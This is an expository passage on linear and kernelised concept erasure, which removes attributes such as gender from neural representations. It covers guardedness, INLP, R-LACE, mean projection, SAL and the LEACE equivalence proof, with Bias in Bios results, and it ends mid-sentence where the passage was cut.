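# Linear and kernelised concept erasure: removing sensitive information from neural representations

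## What it means to erase a concept from a representation

Concept erasure removes one chosen attribute, such as gender or race, from the vectors a neural network computes, while keeping the rest of the information usable. It grew out of 2016 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues on gender in word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Some later methods provably prevent any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. Others target stronger classifiers, but they have weaker guarantees and usually remove more useful information.

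### One vector, two classifiers

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) explains a prediction task using an invented short biography of a woman called Nancy, who graduated from Lehigh University with honours and has years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. A classifier has to predict Nancy's job from the biography without its opening sentence, which states the job. A language model such as BERT first turns the remaining text into a vector of 768 numbers. One classifier predicts "nurse" from that vector, and a second, trained on the same vectors with different labels, predicts "female".

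A text can still contain information about gender after the most obvious gendered words are deleted. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms", then trained classifiers to predict gender on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, where guessing gives 50%. A logistic regression on the words present in each text reached 65.5%, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. Words like "husband" and "mother" still indicated gender, and too many words correlate with gender to delete them all. Concept erasure instead edits the vector that represents the text.

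The vector is the *representation*, written $X$. The *concept* $Z$, here gender, is the attribute to remove, and each training example is labelled with it. The *task label* $Y$, here profession, is what the representation should still help predict. An *eraser* is a function $r$ that maps a representation to an edited one, $r(X)$. It normally receives only the vector, so it also works for people whose gender was not recorded. A *probe* is a classifier trained on representations to test whether they can be used to predict the concept. An *adversary* is any classifier trained after erasure to recover the concept.

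The words "after erasure" matter in that last definition because an eraser must also work against new classifiers trained on its output. For example, the eraser $r(x) = -x$ flips the sign of every number in a vector. A gender classifier trained on the original vectors would fail badly on the flipped ones, but a new classifier trained on the flipped vectors would do exactly as well as the original did before erasure.

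### Removal and preservation

Erasure aims for low *leakage* and high *utility*. Leakage is low when the concept is no easier to predict from $r(X)$ than without any representation. Utility is the amount of useful information that survives. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both aims with vectors that describe laptops. Erasing colour should make grey and silver laptops indistinguishable by colour while preserving all other information about them.

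Removing a concept is trivial if nothing else has to be preserved. If $r(x) = 0$ for every $x$, all biographies have the same vector, so no classifier can tell men from women, but none can tell nurses from surgeons either. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) notes that any constant function satisfies the removal criterion and collapses the representation. Random output has the same defect. The identity function, $r(x) = x$, preserves everything, including the concept that was supposed to be removed.

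Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, write both aims in terms of mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the reduction in uncertainty about $B$ that comes from knowing $A$, and it is zero only if the two are independent. The problem is then

$$\max_r \; I(r(X);X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(r(X);Z) \le \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ close to zero. Mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample, so most papers measure preservation by something easier: the average squared distance between $r(X)$ and $X$, the error made in reconstructing $X$ from $r(X)$, or accuracy on a task. These measures can disagree. The sign flip moves every vector a long way and loses no information whatever.

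### Guardedness

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal of removing a concept $Z$ from a set of vectors. The vectors are guarded for $Z$ with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class predicts $Z$ better than always guessing the most common label.

However, accuracy can miss information about $Z$ in the representation. Suppose 80% of examples have $Z=0$, and the representation splits all the examples into two halves, one with 95% $Z=0$ and the other with 65%. The best guess is $Z=0$ in both halves, so accuracy is 80% with or without the representation. But if the predictor outputs probabilities, the representation reduces its average uncertainty from 0.72 bits to 0.61.

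Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, therefore define guardedness through the loss, the penalty that training minimises. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a class of predictors that includes all constant ones, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss. The best a constant predictor can do is the *trivially attainable loss*,

$$L_\tau = \inf_{b} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b, Z)\big].$$

The edited representation guards $Z$ if nothing in $\mathcal{V}$ improves on that figure:

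$$\inf_{\eta \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(r(X)), Z)\big] = L_\tau .$$

The property is called *linear guardedness* when $\mathcal{V}$ is the class of linear predictors, $\eta(x) = b + Wx$, and the equation holds for every non-negative convex loss. These losses include squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

A claim of erasure is incomplete unless it specifies the class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, because one class may be able to predict $Z$ from the same vectors when another cannot. For example, suppose four equal clusters of points lie in the plane at $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, with $Z=1$ for the first two and $Z=0$ for the last two. Any linear score $ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ averages to $c$ in both groups, so a linear predictor trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant. A predictor that can multiply the coordinates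 classifies every point correctly, since $x_1x_2$ is $1$ when $Z=1$ and $-1$ when $Z=0$.

The choice of loss also matters. A line drawn by hand to cut off the cluster at $(1,1)$ classifies three of the four clusters correctly, for an accuracy of 75% against a floor of 50%. This does not contradict linear guardedness, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) note a similar gap for ranking measures, where some linear score may still rank the two groups better than chance even though a logistic regression fitted to its optimum outputs a constant.

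Real vectors behave much like the four clusters. When Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues erased gender from GloVe word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one small hidden layer still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. The kernelised study used a classifier that compares inputs through a kernel, a similarity function that allows curved boundaries. After linear erasure, this classifier predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

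An ordinary task classifier can also leak the concept. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) show this in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, using a four-cluster layout and a four-class classifier that predicts which quadrant a point lies in. Each boundary between two classes is a straight line, yet the predicted quadrant reveals $Z$ completely. They also prove that, under a simplifying restriction on the models, a classifier with only two outputs cannot leak a binary concept this way. This proof does not cover a profession classifier, which has many more than two outputs.

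When $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, guardedness means full statistical independence. This standard is demanding and not always relevant. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even though an interceptor with limited computing power cannot decipher them. The paper's measure, $\mathcal{V}$-information, counts only the information that predictors in a specified class can use. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell base their definition of guardedness on this measure.

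Guardedness is also relative to a particular dataset. An eraser fitted to a sample guarantees linear guardedness on that sample but not necessarily on new examples, as He and colleagues point out. Guardedness over a whole dataset also does not imply guardedness within a subset of it, such as the nurses alone.

### Means, covariance and projection

$\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the mean representation, and $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1]$ is the mean among examples with $Z=1$. The covariance of two numbers, $\mathrm{Cov}(a,b) = \mathbb{E}[ab] - \mathbb{E}[a]\mathbb{E}[b]$, is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when there is no linear trend between them. The covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$ contains the covariance of every pair of coordinates of $X$. The *cross-covariance* matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariance of each coordinate of $X$ with each coordinate of $Z$.

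For a binary concept, let $p$ be the share of examples with $Z=1$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the means of coordinate $X_i$ in the two groups. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z) = p\,m_1 - p\,\big(p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0\big) = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0).$$

The covariance vanishes exactly when the group means coincide, and equal group means turn out to be all that linear guardedness requires.

A *projection* flattens space onto a line, plane or larger subspace, and applying it twice changes nothing further. To remove the direction $w$ at a right angle, compute

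$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

With $w = (1,0)$, orthogonal projection moves the point $(3,4)$ to $(0,4)$. Afterwards $w \cdot r(x) = 0$ for every $x$, so a linear classifier that scores inputs along $w$ gives them all the same score. An *oblique* projection moves points onto the same subspace along a different direction. For example, sliding points along $(1,1)$ takes $(3,4)$ to $(0,1)$, which also has no component along $w$.

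### The standard test

Most papers on erasure report results on the Bias in Bios dataset. De-Arteaga and colleagues built it by searching sixteen web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. They gave each biography a binary gender label based on its gendered words, and they acknowledge that this erases people who do not fit either label.

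To test an eraser, a researcher computes a representation for each biography, fits the eraser on the training portion, and edits all the vectors. Newly trained probes then try to predict gender from the edited vectors to measure leakage, and a profession classifier measures utility. The floor for the gender probes is majority-class accuracy, the score from always predicting the more common gender. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) trains several nonlinear adversaries and reports the highest accuracy among them. That accuracy is still only a lower bound on leakage, since an untried adversary might do better.

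Papers often add a fairness measure, the *true-positive-rate gap*. For each profession $y$ it compares how often the classifier, whose prediction is $\hat{Y}$, recognises women and men who really do have that profession:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=\text{female}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=\text{male}, Y=y).$$

In the original study, a classifier based on which words appeared in each text correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made an existing imbalance worse. Researchers combine the gaps for all professions into one figure by taking their root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap.

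Belrose and colleagues ran this test on BERT vectors with their linear eraser. Logistic regression could no longer predict gender above chance. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the root-mean-square gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, so about a third of the reduction remained. Linear guardedness over the whole dataset does not directly limit differences within one profession.

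The gap also needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that ignored its input would have a gap of zero. In Saillenfest's comparison, a nonlinear eraser called KRaM had the smallest gap on this dataset, 0.056 compared with 0.164 for the original vectors, but profession accuracy dropped from 80.0% to 51.2%.

### Frozen vectors and task labels

*Post-hoc* erasure leaves the network frozen and edits only its output vectors, so it works for someone who has the vectors but not the model. To use it inside a classifier, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues place the eraser just before the last layer and refit only that layer. Fine-tuning instead retrains the network's weights so that it stops producing the concept. This requires access to the model and more computation, and it does not guarantee success. In tests by Akbari and colleagues on fine-tuned BERT vectors, gender could still be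 predicted with accuracy 14 percentage points above chance after applying the best of the earlier methods.

Methods also differ in whether they use task labels in addition to the concept labels that every eraser needs for fitting. *Supervised* erasure uses task labels, so it can protect information about profession, for example, while removing gender. *Unsupervised* erasure has no task labels and has to keep as much other information as possible, which suits vectors that will serve many purposes. Task labels help, but a better method can make up for not having them. On BERT vectors, with gender accuracy reduced to about 56%, roughly chance, Akbari and colleagues' Obliviator kept about 61% profession accuracy with task labels and 56% without. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) kept about 74% at the same level of leakage without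 task labels.

### What erasure is for

Much of this work is about fairness, because a hiring tool that cannot detect gender in an application should be less able to discriminate by it. Simai and colleagues warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness, because an attribute can be entangled with content the task needs, and incomplete erasure can give false reassurance.

Researchers also use erasure to find out what information a model relies on. For example, they remove information about parts of speech from a language model's internal vectors and measure how much worse it predicts text. The edit has to be small for this purpose, because otherwise the worse predictions may come from losing other information.

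Concept erasure can also help protect shared data. Hospitals can exchange vectors computed from chest X-rays instead of the images themselves, so that others can train a detector for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The same vectors may reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. He et al. consider a participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had chest tubes, trains a classifier on their vectors and applies it to the other hospitals' vectors. The attacker could use any kind of classifier, so a proof that linear classifiers will fail covers only part of the risk.

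## Earlier methods: adversarial training and repeated projection

Researchers first tried to remove concepts by training a network against an adversary. Later methods left the network unchanged and projected its vectors instead, which made erasure easier to check but often removed far more dimensions than necessary. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of directions a method removed to stop linear classifiers from predicting gender fell from as many as 300 to one.

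### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training changes the network that produces the vectors. An encoder turns a text into a representation $X$, a task classifier predicts $Y$ from it, and an adversary predicts $Z$ from it. The adversary minimises its own loss $L_Z$, while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

$$L_Y - L_Z ,$$

where $L_Y$ is the loss on the task. In practice, programmers insert a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. It passes $X$ forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The same training step therefore makes the adversary better at predicting $Z$ and changes the encoder to make that prediction harder. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on removal.

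Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested adversarial removal on tweets. They trained an encoder, a small recurrent network, to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and tried to remove information about the author's race, which was estimated from location and wording. Both labels were balanced, so guessing gave 50% accuracy. Without an adversary, a classifier trained on the representations predicted race with 64.5% accuracy. When they added an adversary, its accuracy soon fell to about 50% and stayed there, which looked like complete removal.

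They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. When the adversary scored 49.0%, the new classifier scored 56.0%, and it scored 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. Adversarial training had optimised the encoder against only one adversary, using that adversary's current weights at each step. New classifiers also beat chance on the encoder's own training data, so overfitting does not explain the result.

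Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the sentiment task at all. Setting $\lambda$ to 5 also left sentiment accuracy at chance.

Adversarial training failed more severely in BERT. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the model to predict professions from biographies while training it against an adversary that predicted gender. The adversary's accuracy ended close to chance, yet new classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

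### Removing a gender direction from word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), looked for gender in the differences between paired words, such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". They found the main directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ of these differences by principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. They then removed those directions from words that should be neutral:

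$$r(x) = x - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot x)\, b_j ,$$

with each $b_j$ of length one. They also adjusted the vectors so that neutral words were equally far from the male and female words of a pair.

The edit was tested on analogies that the embeddings generate. Before the edit, the analogies rated most biased included "midwife : doctor" (10) and "nurse : surgeon" (9). Afterwards, the highest rating was 8, for "hostess : bartender".

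After this edit, a neutral word has no component along the gender direction, so its measured bias along that direction is zero. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the distances between the edited words and found that they still reflected gender. In one test, they took the 100 nearest neighbours of a profession and counted how many had leaned male or female before the edit. "Chemist" can have no component along "he" minus "she" and still sit among other scientific professions that originally leaned male. They concluded that two popular debiasing methods mostly hid the bias.

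Later experiments showed that the chosen directions captured little of the gender information. After Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues removed ten directions given by gendered word pairs, a linear classifier still predicted the gender association of other words with 80.7% accuracy. When they removed ten directions learned from labelled words, accuracy was 54.4%. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues removed up to ten principal components and saw no significant change in how accurately gender could be predicted.

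### Iterative nullspace projection

The learned directions came from *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020. The null space of a linear classifier with weights $w$ is the set of vectors for which $w \cdot x = 0$, so the classifier gives them all the same score. For a binary concept, INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict $Z$ from $X$, and call its weights $w_1$.
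2. Project every vector onto the null space of that classifier, using $P_1 = I - w_1 w_1^\top / (w_1^\top w_1)$.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, remove its direction $w_2$ in the same way, and continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common label.

The eraser is $r(x) = P_n \cdots P_2 P_1 x$. Each classifier's weights are perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the product is an orthogonal projection, and later steps do not restore what earlier steps removed.

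Each round removes one dimension, and INLP often needs many rounds because the best direction for predicting a concept is usually not the best direction to remove. Suppose gender is $Z = 1$ or $Z = -1$ in equal numbers, and each person has the vector

$$X = (Z + N,\; N),$$

where $N$ is unrelated to gender and follows a standard normal distribution. Subtracting the coordinates gives $Z$ exactly, so the best classifier has weights $(1,-1)$. Once INLP removes that direction, both coordinates equal $(Z + 2N)/2$. A new classifier can still predict gender with 69% accuracy, so INLP removes a second direction, and nothing is left. Removing the direction $(1,0)$ at the start would have left $(0, N)$, which contains no information about gender and all the information about $N$.

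The type of classifier can make this worse. The original experiments mostly used support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that such a boundary depends on the points at the edges of the two groups and can ignore most of the data.

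On the biographies dataset, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues ran 300 rounds on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. In each round they trained the classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen profession, to remove gender within professions as well as overall. The root-mean-square true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Each round removes more dimensions when the concept has more categories. *LEACE* reports that removing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT took away 360 dimensions in 20 rounds.

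Removing so many dimensions also makes results hard to interpret. After 35 rounds of removing gender from GloVe word embeddings, the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489, but most of this improvement came from having fewer dimensions. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.478 by removing gender with one projection and then applying 34 random ones, and 0.447 with 35 random projections alone.

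### Damage to features the task needs

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that INLP can damage task features even under favourable conditions. They assume that some coordinates contain only the concept and others only the task, and that the concept coordinates alone predict $Z$ perfectly. The probe may still use the task coordinates, because a maximum-margin classifier maximises its distance from the nearest points. If the task coordinates also happen to separate the two groups among those points, giving these coordinates some weight increases that distance.

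For example, let $g$ be a gender coordinate and $q$ a profession coordinate, and suppose the probe's weights are $(2,1)$. The projection is then

$$(g,\,q) \;\mapsto\; \left(\tfrac{g-2q}{5},\; \tfrac{4q-2g}{5}\right),$$

so the new profession coordinate depends on gender. Two people with $q=1$ and gender coordinates $3$ and $-3$ end up with profession coordinates $-0.4$ and $2$. A classifier that predicts profession from the sign of this coordinate treated them alike before the erasure and treats them differently after it. Later projections cannot undo the mixing, and with enough of them INLP can reduce every vector to zero.

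Kumar and colleagues tested this in practice with task classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each one only on examples with the same concept label, so a good eraser should have left its accuracy unchanged. In one dataset, the task was to detect contradictions between two sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the concept was correlated with the task in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance. In two Twitter datasets, with gender and race as the concepts, accuracy fell below 60% under the same condition.

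Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words, the concept to be erased was sentence length, and the two labels agreed on 80% of examples. Task accuracy did not begin to drop until iteration 27. By then, changing only the length-related part of a sentence moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure.

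The task classifier stayed frozen in these runs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, however, recommend refitting it, which can recover accuracy if the information is still in the vectors. The results are more damaging for studies that erase a concept and use the drop in accuracy to measure how far a model relies on it, because here accuracy dropped even though the classifier had not used the concept.

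### R-LACE: choosing the projection in a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues looked for a projection that would remove as few directions as possible. Their method, *relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure* or R-LACE, is a game between a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ and a projection $P$ that removes $k$ directions:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(z_n,\, \theta^\top P x_n\big).$$

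Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, such as cross-entropy, and $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains every orthogonal projection that removes $k$ of the $d$ dimensions. The classifier minimises the loss and the projection maximises it. INLP optimises only the classifier, then removes the direction the classifier used.

The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ is awkward to search by gradient steps because it has gaps. In the plane, one projection removes the horizontal coordinate and another removes the vertical one, but their average halves both coordinates and is not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches the *convex hull* of $\mathcal{P}_k$, which contains all the projections and all their weighted averages. This set is called the *Fantope*:

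$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{A : A = A^\top,\; 0 \preceq A \preceq I,\; \mathrm{tr}(A) = d-k\}.$$

The middle condition means that every eigenvalue of $A$ lies between 0 and 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales vectors along a direction that it does not rotate. A true projection has the eigenvalue 0 for each direction it removes and 1 for each it keeps, while a matrix in the Fantope can also shrink a direction partially. The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(A)$, is the sum of the eigenvalues, and fixing it at $d-k$ limits how much the matrix can remove in total.

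Training alternates between gradient steps that lower the classifier's loss and gradient steps on $P$ that raise it. A step on $P$ usually takes it outside the Fantope, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest matrix inside. It does this by subtracting the same number from every eigenvalue and clipping the results to $[0, 1]$, choosing the number so that the clipped values add up to $d-k$. After training, it keeps the $d-k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues, which gives a true projection.

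This procedure may not find the best projection. The paper treats the relaxed game as convex–concave, a well-understood type, but for a fixed $\theta$ the cross-entropy loss is also convex in $P$, whereas a guarantee for the maximisation would require it to be concave. The objective also did not settle smoothly in practice. The procedure therefore includes a check that adversarial training lacked. It regularly pauses, freezes $P$ and trains a classifier to convergence, then keeps a projection that reduces the classifier to majority-class accuracy.

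In experiments, R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by removing a single direction. On GloVe embeddings, their accuracy fell to almost 50%, which INLP had not reached after removing 20 directions. The table shows the results for biographies encoded by BERT without fine-tuning, where always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy.

| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
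|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

Removing 100 directions lowered profession accuracy by less than two points with R-LACE and by more than seven with INLP, so the choice of directions matters as well as their number. As with INLP, nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender from the GloVe vectors edited with R-LACE, with over 90% accuracy.

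The game needs no training when the classifier is a linear regression with squared error and the data have mean zero. The best projection then removes the cross-covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$, which is a single vector when $Z$ is a single number. This makes the covariance between the edited vectors and $Z$ zero, so the regression can do no better than predict the average of $Z$.

### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

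*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that closed-form solutions have removed the need to train a linear eraser. Two of the earliest such solutions need only simple averages over the labelled data.

*Mean projection*, from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, removes the difference between the two group means. With $\mu_1 = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1]$ and $\mu_0 = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0]$,

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

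The two means differ only along $w$, so they coincide after the projection. On GloVe embeddings, one such projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on gender to 50.6%, and INLP needed 14 rounds to match it. Mean projection also disturbed the embeddings less. It changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while INLP changed 43 after 35 rounds.

Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few extreme points can pull a group's mean away from most of its members. Suppose 99 men have the value 0 along some direction, one man has the value 100, and 100 women all have the value 1. Both means are 1, so mean projection removes nothing, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 199 of the 200 people correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore propose a variant that uses the Tukey median, a central point that outliers affect less. The variant guarantees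 a minimum number of classification errors, but computing the median exactly is impractical in hundreds of dimensions.

*Spectral attribute removal*, or SAL, comes from Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. It begins with the singular value decomposition of the cross-covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma_{XZ} = U S V^\top .$$

The first column of $U$ is the direction in the representation that has the greatest covariance with any direction in the labels. Each later column has the greatest covariance among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones, and the diagonal entries of $S$ give the sizes of these covariances. SAL removes the first $k$ columns, written $U_k$:

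$$r(x) = (I - U_k U_k^\top)\, x .$$

For a binary concept, SAL with $k=1$ is the same as mean projection. Recall that the cross-covariance with a 0-or-1 concept is proportional to the difference in group means,

$$\Sigma_{XZ} = p(1-p)\,w ,$$

where $p$ is the share of examples with $Z=1$.

The decomposition of a single column has just one direction with non-zero covariance, the column itself scaled to length one, so $U_1 = \pm\, w/\lVert w \rVert$. Substituting this into the SAL formula gives

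$$I - U_1 U_1^\top = I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w},$$

which is mean projection. Giving each gender its own 0-or-1 column changes nothing, because the second column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is then just the negative of the first.

Shao and colleagues nevertheless had to remove two directions from GloVe embeddings. Removing one left gender prediction accuracy unchanged, and removing two brought it to 50.2%. Uncentred data would explain this. The formula assumes that $X$ has mean zero. If it does not, the matrix has the columns $p\mu_1$ and $(1-p)\mu_0$. Its leading direction can then be the average that both groups share, which contains no information about gender, with the difference between the groups appearing only in the second direction.

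Shao and colleagues also found SAL much faster than INLP, taking 0.35 seconds rather than 35 minutes to compute the projection for BERT representations of biographies. Removing two directions with SAL reduced profession accuracy from 80% to 78% and the true-positive-rate gap from 0.21 to 0.09. INLP reduced the gap further, to 0.06, but lowered accuracy to 69%. SAL also needed fewer concept labels. In a balanced sentiment task with race labels for only 5,000 of 100,000 tweets, it kept sentiment accuracy at 76%, while INLP reduced it to 57%.

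Neither paper proved that its projection prevents every linear classifier trained with a convex loss from recovering the concept. *LEACE* later proved this for mean projection, and for SAL when $k$ equals the rank of $\Sigma_{XZ}$.

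## When linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept

Mean projection gives men and women the same average vector. *LEACE* proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to prevent every linear predictor trained with a convex loss from learning anything about gender. The proof also gives a quick test for many erasers, including mean projection and spectral attribute removal. However, the guarantee applies to average loss rather than accuracy, and it holds exactly only on the data used to fit the eraser.

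### Five equivalent conditions

Suppose a concept has $k$ categories, and category $i$ makes up a share $p_i > 0$ of the examples. The label $Z$ is then a list of $k$ numbers, with a 1 for the example's own category and 0 everywhere else. Let $\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i]$ be the mean representation in category $i$, and let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[X]$ be the overall mean. According to the theorem, the following conditions are equivalent, so if one of them holds, they all do:

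1. $X$ linearly guards $Z$.
2. Under every non-negative convex loss, no linear predictor $\eta(x) = b + Wx$ does better than the best constant.
3. Every category has the same mean, so $\mu_i = \mu$ for all $i$.
4. The cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero.
5. Every linear predictor has the same average output in every category.

*LEACE* defines a random vector as guarded if no other random vector would make $Z$ harder to predict. Equivalently, no predictor beats the best constant prediction. If a vector is always zero, every predictor gives a constant output, so the lowest possible loss is the trivially attainable loss $L_\tau$. No vector can raise the lowest possible loss above $L_\tau$, because a linear predictor can always give a constant output by setting $W = 0$.

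### Equal means stop every convex loss

The proof that equal means are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function's values is at least as large as the function's value at the average. For example, the average of 1 and 3 is 2, whose square is 4, while the average of their squares is 5.

Suppose every category has mean $\mu$, and take any linear predictor. Its expected loss satisfies

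$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z)\big] &= \sum_i p_i \, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), i) \mid Z=i\big] \\
&\ge \sum_i p_i \, \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z=i],\, i\big) \\
&= \sum_i p_i \, \mathcal{L}(b + W\mu_i,\, i) \\
&= \sum_i p_i \, \mathcal{L}(b + W\mu,\, i).
\end{aligned}
$$

The inequality follows from applying Jensen's inequality within each category. The next step holds because a linear predictor's average output equals its output at the average input, and the last step holds because every category has the same mean. The final line is the loss of a predictor that outputs the constant $b + W\mu$ for every input, so the original predictor cannot have a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

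Intuitively, a linear predictor can do no better than it would if every example were replaced by the mean of its category. If all the categories have the same mean, it can do no better than a predictor that ignores the input.

The proof does not cover nonlinear predictors, such as the product $x_1x_2$ that separated the four clusters earlier. It also does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss.

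### Unequal means always leak

The other direction requires only cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises. Logistic regression turns the scores $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_k$ into probabilities $q_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and the loss is $-\log q_i$ when $i$ is the true category. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\eta_i$ is $q_i - Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is 1 for the true category and 0 otherwise.

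The best constant predictor gives each category its actual share, $q_i = p_i$, and has all its weights at zero. Let $W_i$ be the weights that produce the score $\eta_i$. At the constant predictor, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to $W_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_i - Z_i)\,X\big] = p_i\,\mu - p_i\,\mu_i = p_i(\mu - \mu_i).$$

If no linear predictor beats the constant predictor, the constant predictor is at a minimum of the loss, so this gradient is zero. Since $p_i > 0$, this implies $\mu_i = \mu$. If the means differ, a small change of the weights in the direction $\mu_i - \mu$ lowers the loss, so logistic regression can learn something about the concept.

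Testing with one loss is therefore enough to know the result for all the others. If a logistic regression trained to its optimum does no better than a constant, the class means are equal. A linear predictor trained with squared error, or with the hinge loss that support vector machines use, then cannot do better than a constant either.

The link to the cross-covariance takes one line. The covariance of $X$ with $Z_i$ is

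$$\mathbb{E}[X Z_i] - \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Z_i] = p_i(\mu_i - \mu),$$

which is column $i$ of $\Sigma_{XZ}$. It is zero exactly when $\mu_i = \mu$. It is also the negative of the gradient above, so the cross-covariance gives the direction in which logistic regression first moves its weights when it starts from the best constant.

The condition on average outputs also has a short proof. The average output in category $i$ is $b + W\mu_i$, which is the same for every category if the means are equal. Conversely, each coordinate of $x$ is a linear predictor, so if every linear predictor has the same average output in all categories, the means must be equal.

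*LEACE* calls this last condition *statistical parity*. As a fairness standard, the term usually means that a decision, such as an invitation to interview, goes to the same share of each group. Here it means only that the groups have the same average score, so one group may still have a larger share of its members above a cutoff.

These equivalences hold only for categorical concepts. If $Z$ is a number, such as age, zero cross-covariance still prevents linear regression with squared error from predicting $Z$ better than a constant, but the guarantee does not extend to other convex losses.

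### A test for erasers

Most linear erasers have the form $r(x) = Px + b$, where $P$ is a matrix and $b$ a fixed vector. Functions of this form are called *affine*. Adding a constant does not affect covariance, so

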